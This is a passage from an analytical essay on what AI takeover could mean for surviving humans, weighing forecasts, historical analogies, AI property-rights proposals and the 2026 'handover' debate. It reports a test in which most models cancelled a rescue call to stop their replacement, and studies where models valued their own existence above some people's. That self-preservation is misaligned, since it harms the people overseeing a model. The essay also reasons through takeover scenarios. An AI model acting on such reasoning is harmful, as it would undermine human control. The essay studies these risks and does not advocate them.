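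Yudkowsky assumes something like the first goal when he says Arnault's wealth makes no difference. Governments act more like the second when they spend a little on many things. Nobody knows which better describes a future AI. If the first does, the AI would not give people any more even if it had a billion times the resources.

Greenblatt has since explained that he means a different sort of care, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources to avoid killing people who already exist. Most humans seem to have something like this. Few would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an empty galaxy, even though a galaxy contains roughly a hundred billion stars. Without diminishing returns on resources, an AI that merely preferred a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, would trade them for the galaxy, but one with this scruple would still keep them alive.

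So it matters which of these training instils, and current behaviour may not reveal it, because a chatbot that refuses to hurt anyone for a small reward has never had the chance to gain something as large as a galaxy by doing so.

### Care that changes people

Even if an AI set aside a billionth of the universe for people, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the result would be bad. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort any slight care for humans. They imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that fits an energy budget, including one for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't kill one another, or hold them for ever to the values of the 2020s. It might digitise everyone and leave them in a simulated world, where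 the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator. It might decide that worms are people too and build a paradise for nematodes, which far outnumber humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are examples, not predictions. Their *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* compares an AI preserving humans to people conserving wildlife. People fight to save pandas but neglect the giant earwig. Some parasitic flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Many conservationists would at least make the larvae numb their hosts first if they had the technology. An AI that preserved humans might find some human states of mind just as repellent, and breed people without loneliness, or without music.

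Being valued for a particular trait could be worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that loves human symmetry. It would get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the copies using few resources than by letting everyone move about freely. Chicken breeders similarly kept the bird but reshaped its body.

Such changes need not look hostile in the formula, because the AI decides what counts as *W*, the measure of how well people fare. Altering people until they score highly may take fewer resources than giving them what they need now.

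Christiano thinks this makes ordinary helpfulness sound harder than it is. If you try to help creatures and they hate what you are doing, you normally stop and try something else. You don't need a complete theory of what is good for them to notice that they would rather not die. Soares replied that people's wishes are inconsistent, so a helper could grant them one by one and lead people to an outcome they would never have agreed to. He also became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

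A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs that learn from human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without particularly liking humans. Such an AI would not want to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone. It would have less to distort in this rule, because following it doesn't require a picture of an ideal human. But the rule may not keep anyone alive. Leaving a population alone would not save it if the sun were gone, and many of the dependent populations in the earlier cases needed to be fed as well as left alone.

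### Soares and Christiano on how people would die

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50 percent. He complained that Soares had not explained why it was even that high, since sparing people would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of the AIs' resources. Even a slight preference for or against human survival outweighs such a small gain, so the argument should be about those preferences.

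Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI at war may need to grow a few days faster than its enemy, or to take resources that humans are using. Weaker AIs might also kill people during the takeover because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Or AIs might have some other preference that humans get in the way of, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers complete indifference possible, but a less likely cause of death than any of these.

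Soares answered that he meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, because many people doubt even that. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he does not count as survival. He also doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects one AI to pull ahead quickly.

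Another commenter objected that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain is misleading if the speaker mainly means that humanity will lose the universe. The objection seems right. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether people end up dead or in an alien zoo, because he cares far more about the rest of the universe.

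They disagree partly about how quickly AI would gain power. An AI that gains overwhelming power in days could spare people because they would pose little threat to it. If power shifts over years, among several AIs, humans can still launch missiles, sabotage data centres or build a rival system, so killing them becomes more useful. A reader of Greenblatt pointed out that a bloodless takeover is easiest to imagine in the sudden scenario, which Greenblatt thinks is less likely.

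Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. The reader had already objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, which an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens. Such rulers are a reasonable comparison when it comes to needing workers, but they still need soldiers.

### A 2026 reply

Greenblatt's average of one half includes many outcomes in which a large minority or a small majority of people die. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that such outcomes are unlikely. In his view, people would fight if they saw that the oceans were going to boil, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions would die by accident only if the AI cared just enough to choose a gentle takeover but too little to mind killing billions afterwards.

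Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills around half the passengers. Hospitals, power grids and armies can likewise limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin also expects a rogue AI to be less rational than Greenblatt does, because today's systems tend to defy people when they are confused or playing a malicious character, rather than after calculating how many galaxies a choice would lose them.

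Levin's own estimates are a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. From these Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. That seems to come from taking all of the first group and half of the second, then dividing by their combined probability:

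(0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If so, the calculation leaves out any takeover that kills fewer than 1 percent of people. If a tenth of the 63 percent were bloodless takeovers, the average would fall to about 76 percent. The 89 percent therefore depends partly on which outcomes count as takeovers.

The argument about fighting back is better, but it depends on people having the means to fight. The Blackfeet had every reason to resist in 1884, but an army captain could laugh at the idea. Greenblatt is mostly describing what happens once AIs hold effectively all power, when people might see the sea warming and be unable to stop it.

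### Comfortable and powerless for good

Nesov is more hopeful than any of these writers that people would be comfortable, but hardly more hopeful that they would have power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that useless humans would escape the harms that farm animals suffer, and that a superintelligence that decided to keep them at all could do so extremely well with a tiny share of its resources. In the comments, Nesov gives a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of futures that warp people against their considered wishes. The remaining 77 percent or so is presumably mostly comfortable disempowerment.

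Much of what happens to farm animals happens because people use them, but being of no use did not protect the Blackfeet, or the French asylum patients who starved while other people were given priority. Both groups suffered mostly from neglect, which can happen without any motive.

Nesov would answer that a superintelligence is competent. Looking after people takes attention, which was scarce in Congress but might be plentiful for an AI. That difference from the historical cases may well be enough once an AI has decided to look after people, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to decide that. The German asylum patients were not kept alive, even though they cost very little to feed. Weevils digest the bacteria that built their shells, and hatcheries don't spare even a few male chicks. Nesov hopes that the slight regard his argument requires will come from training on human writing, or from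 early AIs that grow cautious and delay superintelligence until they know how to make it safe for weaker minds, including their own.

The objection that an AI would harm people as a side effect is harder to answer. One commenter argued that an AI's construction projects would eventually interfere with humanity, and that people's treatment of Indigenous nations gives no reason for optimism. Nesov replied that the AI would have to decide to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve. The method requiring the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and rebuild their bodies later. A superintelligence determined to use even fewer could let everyone die, then restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs acting as the first parents and neighbours. He acknowledges that this "kills the presently living humans".

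Nesov's hopeful 77 percent is a forecast for the future of humanity, which he defines as whatever develops out of present civilization. In the distant future, that might include no biological humans. Its inhabitants might also have no direct access to the physical world, so they couldn't harm the AI. They could live well and govern themselves as long as the superintelligence kept supplying the computers they run on.

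Even a fairly kind AI might not keep biological humans for long. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) assumes that superintelligence arrives smoothly and is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but still predicts that most biological humans will be gone 10 to 80 years later. Some might die out rather than be killed, and others might become software without clearly having consented. A motive to spare people now alive doesn't obviously extend to children they haven't had. An AI could satisfy that motive by giving everyone a long, pleasant life and contraceptives, which the government also plans to give the last mares at Carter Reservoir.

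## What has protected populations of no use, and would it work against an AI?

An AI that kept people alive out of slight regard could stop if the regard faded. Several populations of no use to anyone powerful have had something firmer to rely on, such as a treaty, a remote island or a religion. (Votes and strikes have protected people too, but only where rulers could lose power or needed their work.)

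### Promises made by the strongest party

Wild horses in the American West are kept alive partly by a clause that Congress has to keep renewing. A treaty seems more secure, because in theory neither side can change it alone. In 1867 the Kiowa and Comanche signed a treaty with the United States that required written consent from three-quarters of their adult men before they could lose any more of their shared land.

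*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), a US Supreme Court decision, describes how the tribes lost about two million acres anyway. In 1892 government commissioners collected 456 signatures for a sale. The local Indian agent, who stood to receive land under the deal, certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures more than enough. Payment records later showed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the commissioners were 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had told them they would get $2.50 an acre, when the price was about a dollar. Congress approved the sale in 1900, with changes the tribes had not agreed to, by attaching it to a bill about a reservation in Idaho.

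The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. The court did not investigate the fraud or count the signatures, because it held that Congress could override the treaty in any case. It presumed that Congress had acted "in perfect good faith", called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment", and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress. The president had opened the land to settlers while the appeal was pending.

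The Creek Nation fared better in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexual offences. He argued that the state had no power to try him, because the crimes took place on land the United States had promised to the Creeks in the 1830s. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "Because Congress has not said otherwise, we hold the government to its word." The ruling meant that most of Tulsa was on a reservation.

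But the losing party was Oklahoma, which is much weaker than the federal government. Gorsuch's opinion cites *Lone Wolf* for Congress's power to break its own treaties, and requires only that Congress do so clearly. On-Toli's *Three years after landmark ruling, Congress silent on tribal jurisdiction in Oklahoma* reports that the court limited the ruling's scope in 2022. In April 2026 the court declined, without comment, to hear a tribal citizen's challenge to state income tax, according to the Oklahoma Bar Association's *Reservation Realities*. The Oklahoma governor's office, in *Governor Stitt Applauds U.S. Supreme Court for Upholding Equal Tax Rules* (2026), announced that this confirmed the state's power to tax, although declining to hear a case doesn't settle the question in it.

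The United States' promise to the Creeks lasted because the US government is divided. No outsider could have enforced the promise, but US courts can rule against a state, and Congress finds it hard to pass a law even when many of its members would like a reservation to disappear. The Willowbrook decree also relied on a court separate from the officials it gave orders to. A society of many AIs might have similar divisions, and people might benefit from them, but a single dominant AI could break a promise as soon as it decided to.

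### Giving AIs something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law before any AI is that strong. Salib and Goldstein expect an AI company to shut down or retrain any AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, which gives such an AI a reason to strike first. Humans who foresee this have a reason to strike even sooner. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would prefer peace to war, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

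A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a cancer drug, for instance, in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Billions of small deals like this would make both sides richer, and a war would end the trade. A court could also punish an AI that broke the law by taking its property.

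One of their examples shows why even selfish parties might keep the peace. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. It is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to each side, so both should prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. The example can be extended to include trade. Suppose an AI owns a share *x* of everything and expects future trade with humans to be worth *t*. If it cares only about resources, it should keep the peace as long as

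*x* + *t* > *p*(1 − *d*)

where *p* is its chance of winning and *d* is the share a war would destroy. An AI that already owns 90 percent of everything would be foolish to fight on even odds. But if it is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, the right-hand side is 1. Peace then depends on whether trading with humans is worth more to the AI than the tenth of the world they still own.

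Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable for a surprisingly long time. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and which is better than people at everything but short of computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip to look for primes. People don't need chips to live, so employing them would use up few. If the AI were instead short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

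Some AIs might be so strong that they would have little to fear from war with humans and little to gain from trade with them. Salib and Goldstein write that granting such AIs rights would make no difference, because "we are dead either way." They suggest ways to delay this, such as forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or building a system that would cripple chip production if an AI attacked. Granting AIs rights could also backfire if an AI used its earnings to become that strong.

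They reject the simpler idea of giving AIs a legal right not to be shut down without good reason. Humans could withdraw the right whenever they gained by doing so, and an AI would know this. The argument applies just as strongly to people after an AI takeover, because their right not to be harmed would depend on AIs that might gain by withdrawing it.

### Would AIs fear being next?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, defends a similar proposal without assuming that humans have any work to offer. People would live on income from land and shares. AIs would leave them alone because an AI that saw humans lose everything would worry that its own turn was coming. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.)

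In Assadi's example, the other 49 states could amend the constitution to take about a trillion dollars of Alaskan property and share it out, and Alaska couldn't stop them. They refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly, Assadi thinks, because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. The Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, and industrial output fell by about 80 percent.

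In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could distinguish between those that do useful work and those that don't. Assadi replies that every AI may become obsolete one day, and so has a reason to oppose a rule that the obsolete lose their property. His argument works only if AIs expect to be replaced rather than upgraded, and care what happens to them afterwards.

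Property rights would protect humans from AIs only if the AIs saw humans as the same sort of owner as themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge each other by how they treated people.

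American history supports the farmer's side. Native nations lost most of their land under allotment, while other Americans kept buying farms and building factories, evidently without concluding that the government would take their property next. Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokee from the southeast in the 1830s was irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and later wars became more costly. That may be true, but the country could afford those wars. The Cherokee also lost their land even though they had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and were about as well integrated as a separate nation could be.

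Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania a closer match for an AI catastrophe. The Tasmanians had been cut off from the rest of the world for around 10,000 years, and had never shared a legal system with the settlers who destroyed their society. Assadi hopes that many kinds of AI, at different levels of ability, will gradually join the human economy and come to depend on its rules. On AXRP, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps double that if they don't. Much of the remaining danger is that one AI might quickly become so much more powerful than everyone else that nobody could threaten it.

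### Being left alone

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to perhaps 50 people, though nobody has been able to count them properly. They hunt and fish, and they shoot arrows at visitors. India owns the island but has almost no dealings with them. It has made the island a reserve under the *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, and bans outsiders from the surrounding sea. The exam-preparation site Vajiram IAS gives the width of that zone as 5 kilometres, while Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* gives five nautical miles (about 9 kilometres). When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India did not try to punish them.

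The Great Andamanese, who lived on neighbouring islands, show what the Sentinelese have avoided. There were probably about 5,000 of them when Britain founded a prison colony there in 1858. After some early fighting, officials set up homes where they fed the Great Andamanese and tried to win them over. Measles, syphilis and other diseases spread rapidly in these homes. The census counted 625 Great Andamanese in 1901 and 19 in 1961. The few dozen who remain depend heavily on government support. In 1880 a British expedition seized several people from North Sentinel and took them to the colony, where they all fell ill and the adults died.

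India's policy respects the clearest wish the Sentinelese have expressed, which is to be left alone. It also costs little, because India has no use for the island and only needs to patrol the water. On Great Nicobar, farther south, the same regulation protects land used by the Shompen, a forest people who number a few hundred. That island is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in 2022 the government approved a large port, an airport and a new town there, which would require some of the protected land. The government says it will not displace the Shompen, but the town may eventually hold hundreds of thousands of people, who could expose them to many new diseases.

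Land near an expanding AI would presumably become valuable eventually. A boundary would also do little to protect people if the AI's factories heated the whole atmosphere. India can protect the Sentinelese by staying away because the sea around them stays cool without India's help and they produce their own food. By the time of an AI takeover, most people might depend on machines to grow, ship and cook their food, in which case they would starve if the AI simply withdrew.

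### Sacred cows

Many Hindus revere cows, and most Indian states ban or restrict their slaughter. A cow can live for years after she stops giving milk, and tractors have replaced many of the bullocks that used to pull ploughs. Farmers can't legally sell these animals for meat in much of the country, so some turn them loose. India's 2019 livestock census counted about five million stray cattle. They eat plastic from rubbish heaps and wander into traffic, and farmers sit up at night to keep them off the crops.

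Thousands of shelters take in old and abandoned cattle. The law protects these animals from slaughter but does not ensure that they are fed. Some shelters look after them well, but others have far more than they can feed. At Hingonia, a large public shelter near Jaipur, about 500 cattle died within two weeks in 2016 after workers went on strike over unpaid wages. Many starved or sank into the mud.

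A taboo on killing doesn't stop owners from influencing which animals live. In the 1970s the anthropologist Marvin Harris asked farmers in Kerala, in southern India, about their calves. They insisted they would never kill one or let it starve. Yet male calves, which had little value there, were dying at almost twice the rate of females. The farmers said the males were weaker or ate less, and some admitted they let the males suckle only briefly. In parts of northern India where farmers needed oxen, males greatly outnumbered females.

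Buffalo provide much of India's milk but do not have the same religious status as cows, and most states allow their slaughter. A farmer can sell a buffalo for meat when she stops giving milk, so he has some reason to keep her healthy until then. Cows that stop giving milk may live longer than buffalo do, but some live in worse conditions.

Developers could try to give an AI something like reverence for human life. This might protect people more reliably than slight care would, because believers often keep to a taboo even when breaking it would be profitable. In India, this is easier for city voters who support the ban on cow slaughter than for farmers who lose crops to stray cattle. But an AI that refused to kill people could still let them go hungry or prevent them from having children. A useful taboo would also have to cover neglect, and somebody would have to decide what counted as neglect.

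### Friends among the powerful

Some populations of no use have had advocates, including reformers for the Blackfeet, parents for Willowbrook's residents, and admirers of wild horses who write to Congress. After an AI takeover, human advocates would be as powerless as the people they spoke for, so the advocates would have to be AIs.

An AI advocate wouldn't need to be especially powerful. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Suppose that one AI cares about people and controls 1 percent of everything, while the AIs that control the rest are indifferent. It could offer the others ten million times that cost to leave people alone:

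0.01 / 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷

This bargain assumes that the other AIs would keep their side of it and not seize the caring AI's share. It would also show them that they could use humans as hostages against the caring AI. Still, this may be the most hopeful argument for having many AIs, because it requires only one of them to care about humans.

If rival powers don't care about a population, their rivalry protects it only while they have a use for it. In the eighteenth century, Native nations in eastern North America could fight for Britain, France or Spain, so each empire courted them with guns and other goods. Britain's Native allies fought beside it in the War of 1812. At the peace talks, Britain first demanded a separate territory for them, then settled for an article in the 1814 Treaty of Ghent that required the United States to restore the lands and rights they had held in 1811. The United States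 largely ignored the article, and Britain, which had less use for these allies in peacetime, did not make it comply.

Rival AIs might court people in the same way while humans still controlled armies, data centres and governments. Afterwards rivalry could be dangerous, since an AI that paused its growth to protect people would fall behind one that didn't. It also gives more AIs the chance to do harm. On AXRP, Filan suggests that each AI might have a small chance, perhaps 0.5 percent, of seizing some human property, and that others might follow once one had done it. If there were 100 such AIs and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would start would be

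1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. Assadi answers that AIs might police one another, because a theft would threaten the whole system of property. They could do so if the AIs that wanted order were stronger than the thief. The US government was much stronger than the settlers who invaded Cherokee land, but it took the settlers' side.

### Training an AI to care

AI developers are trying to produce a custodian that cares. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's wellbeing and to respect their choices, including ones Claude disagrees with. In the earlier formula, this gives weight to both *a* (how well people fare) and *b* (what they ask for). The constitution's list of considerations for Claude also includes the interests of non-human beings that matter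 morally. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on whose instructions a model should follow.

How current models treat weaker beings might hint at whether an AI would care about people who had become useless. Animals are one test, since they aren't customers and can't complain. In 2025 Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested how language models respond to discrimination against animals. The models usually recognised it but seldom condemned it. When asked to write about the subject, they often made excuses for harming farm animals but refused to excuse harming other animals.

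The models also tended to save one human rather than several animals. But when a question described the human and the animal as having equal mental abilities, they showed no preference for the human, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. This would be worrying in a superintelligence, which would then rank people far below itself. It might still look after them, as many people look after dogs despite ranking them below humans.

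In a second 2025 study, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many possible outcomes and inferred from their choices what they seemed to value. Some choices implied that a model valued its own existence above that of some people. But models' answers to forced choices can change with the wording, so this is weak evidence of a stable preference.

Training can change these attitudes, at least for a while. In a 2026 experiment, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained a model on 3,000 artificial documents designed to encourage compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on example conversations. After further training on about 5,000 examples of unrelated tasks, the advantage had disappeared. Developers train their models in many stages, and a future AI might keep learning after it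 left their control, so its compassion would need to survive a lot of unrelated training.

All of these studies measure what models write when being kind requires no sacrifice. In 2025, Anthropic tested a harsher scenario, in which an executive who planned to replace an AI was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models tested, from several companies, cancelled it at least some of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the scenario extreme and left the models few other options, and those models are now well out of date. A newer model that passed the test might have better values or might have recognised that it was being tested.

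A test cannot show what a model would do with absolute power. Parents have the same uncertainty about their children, but very few children ever get such power.

| Protection | What it needs in order to work | Would an AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Law or treaty | Someone who can enforce it against the strongest party | A single dominant AI would not. A group of AIs that check one another might. |
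| Trade | Peace that is worth more than what the stronger party could seize | Probably at first, but not once people have nothing worth buying. |
| Fear of being next | Strong parties that expect to become weak and see the victims as like themselves | Doubtful, since AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. |
| Being left alone | A population that can feed itself in a place nobody wants | Unlikely on Earth if the AI's industry keeps growing. |
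| Reverence | A custodian that keeps to the rule when breaking it would pay | Possible through training, but a ban on killing still allows neglect. |
| A powerful advocate | An advocate that cares and has the strength or wealth to bargain | Plausible if at least one powerful AI cares and can keep its share. |
| Rivalry | Rivals that need the population, or that can enforce an agreement to spare it | Perhaps early on. Later, competition could make things worse. |
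| Trained-in care | Care that survives later training and very large temptations | Unknown. Developers are trying, but current tests cannot settle it. |

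## What should threat models say about humans who survive without a say?

A protection can keep a population alive and still leave it badly off. India's slaughter bans keep old cows alive, but some of them eat plastic from rubbish heaps. A *threat model*, an account of how a technology could do serious harm, can leave out such outcomes if it covers only whether people survive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents AI as an extinction threat.

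Extinction is a clear outcome to warn about, but a developer could answer that warning by arguing that people would probably survive, without saying what their lives would be like. Survivors could live in at least five quite different ways.

### Five ways to survive

An AI that gave people no weight could leave them alive and harm them by accident. The closest historical parallel is the loss of the bison, when European tanners improved their process for tanning bison hides and nations on the Plains lost their food. Almost any goal could have this effect if pursuing it takes land, water or power and nothing makes the AI consider the people affected. Some people might survive for years in places the AI had not reached, growing what they could as the climate changed. This situation probably would not last, because the harm would grow with the AI's industry.

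An AI that cared slightly about people but had large plans for the planet might confine them using few resources. The United States did something similar when it put several bands on one reservation, and when it moved wild horses from the range to corrals. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark includes a "zookeeper" scenario among twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence. An all-powerful AI keeps some humans for roughly the reasons that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums, because the humans are interesting to look at and use hardly any of its resources. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please visitors more than pandas. He would expect the humans to get food, safety and only enough amusement to keep them interesting to watch.

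Tegmark describes another route to the zoo, which leads to a different kind of life. Engineers design a friendly AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It houses them in a happiness factory, with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for other things. This AI manages people toward a proxy, a number that stands in for what its designers wanted. The sedated wards Goffman described worked in much the same way, because a quiet ward looked well run. Reported happiness would be a particularly bad proxy, since people report more of it once they have stopped expecting much.

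An AI could alter people instead of managing them. Breeders altered the broiler chicken, and American boarding schools tried to alter Native children by taking away their languages and religions. An AI might do it because it valued a single human trait, or because changing people took fewer resources than satisfying them. The children remembered what they had lost, but an adult whose wishes an AI had changed might sincerely thank it for the change.

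Finally, people could live comfortably without political power, much as citizens of the Gulf monarchies do. The AI would care a lot about people's welfare and might grant most of their small requests. They could choose their town, food and religion, but not whether the AI kept ruling.

These outcomes would have different early signs.

| Outcome | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Neglect with side-effect harm | AI-run projects go ahead although nobody has estimated what they will do to the people nearby, or although somebody has. |
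| Confinement on a small budget | Plans protect people by moving them, or by reserving a fixed area or sum for them, and leave the project itself unchanged. |
| Management toward a proxy | Reported satisfaction rises while more people try to leave, appeal or opt out. |
| Alteration | Systems meet their targets by changing what people want. A companion app whose users stop wanting friends would be a small example. |
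| Comfortable care without control | People keep the right to overrule AI decisions but hardly ever do, and fewer of them would know how to manage afterwards. |

### Is losing control as bad as dying out?

Two well-known definitions put all of these outcomes in the same category as extinction if they last. Nick Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's category includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. His estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century covers all three.

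Both philosophers are thinking mainly of people who could live later. Humanity might last for millions of years and settle other stars, so most of what it could lose is in the future. Suppose an AI let people keep a billionth of the reachable universe. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources people have, they would lose 99.9999999 percent of it, which is almost as great a loss as extinction. The loss is worse because it is permanent. People have recovered from plagues, wars and terrible governments, often by learning from them, but they can't act on a lesson if the mistake has taken away their power to act.

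There is a good case for keeping the two apart, though. By Nesov's count about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. At a hundred billion stars each, that comes to

4 × 10¹¹ / 8 × 10⁹ = 50

stars for every person now alive. If the AI really let people use them, it would be odd to call this nearly as bad as killing everyone. The AI might also do something worthwhile with the rest. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include the AI and any happy minds it created.

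It is also hard to know whether a loss of control is permanent, whereas extinction certainly is. Apartheid looked secure to many people in 1970, but it ended in the early 1990s. Human regimes tend to weaken when their rulers die, quarrel or run out of money. An AI that doesn't age and can copy itself would have fewer such moments, so calling its control permanent would be more justified than it has been for any government, but it would still be a forecast.

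The definitions therefore work better as a list of things to avoid than as a ranking. Using them as a ranking also makes forecasts hard to compare. Nesov puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent. If comfortable disempowerment counted as an existential catastrophe, his estimate for existential catastrophe would be 98 percent, because he gives humanity only a 2 percent chance of getting a significant part of the universe.

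### The argument over handover

The ranking became a practical question in the autumn of 2026, because some people in AI were openly considering giving AI lasting control. In October the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in his essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the essay's main distinction, which is between successionists and handoverists. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think that well-aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

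Alexander sketches five versions, with names such as President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman. In the fifth, which he calls God, people build a godlike AI and become convinced that it is fully aligned. He would then prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks God is Alexander's favourite version, and doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also can't see what democracy would mean under it, or when most of humanity would have consented. A more resigned handoverist at one of the big AI companies told her that handing over was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety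 community outside the companies holds some version of the view. This is an impression rather than a count, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) rejects even a benevolent ruler. In his view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wishes, and no settlement can satisfy them all. A permanent peace would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to resist it. On this view, perfect alignment is also impossible, because there is no single human will for an AI to align with. This is a strong objection to an AI that claims to know what humanity wants, but a weaker one to an AI that only keeps the peace and lets people keep quarrelling.

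In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says many people in the industry have accepted handover without endorsing it. He presents this as his own view, not necessarily his employer's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes the lecture behind the essay: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

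On November 25 the dispute reached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of his employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases think it should. She cited anonymous sources for this, but she also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February he had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

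The same day, Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will and called the suggestion absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks.

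People who have compared the denial with his record disagree about it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The nearest thing to a contradiction that he could find was a company slide from 2023, which he doubts the company had fully approved. (According to Mills, a slide from several years ago described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".)

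Both could be partly right, because Amodei could sincerely oppose government by AI and still favour delegating a very large number of tasks to it, and enough delegated tasks can amount to government. The British East India Company began as a trading firm, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the job of collecting Bengal's taxes. Within a few decades it was ruling much of India.

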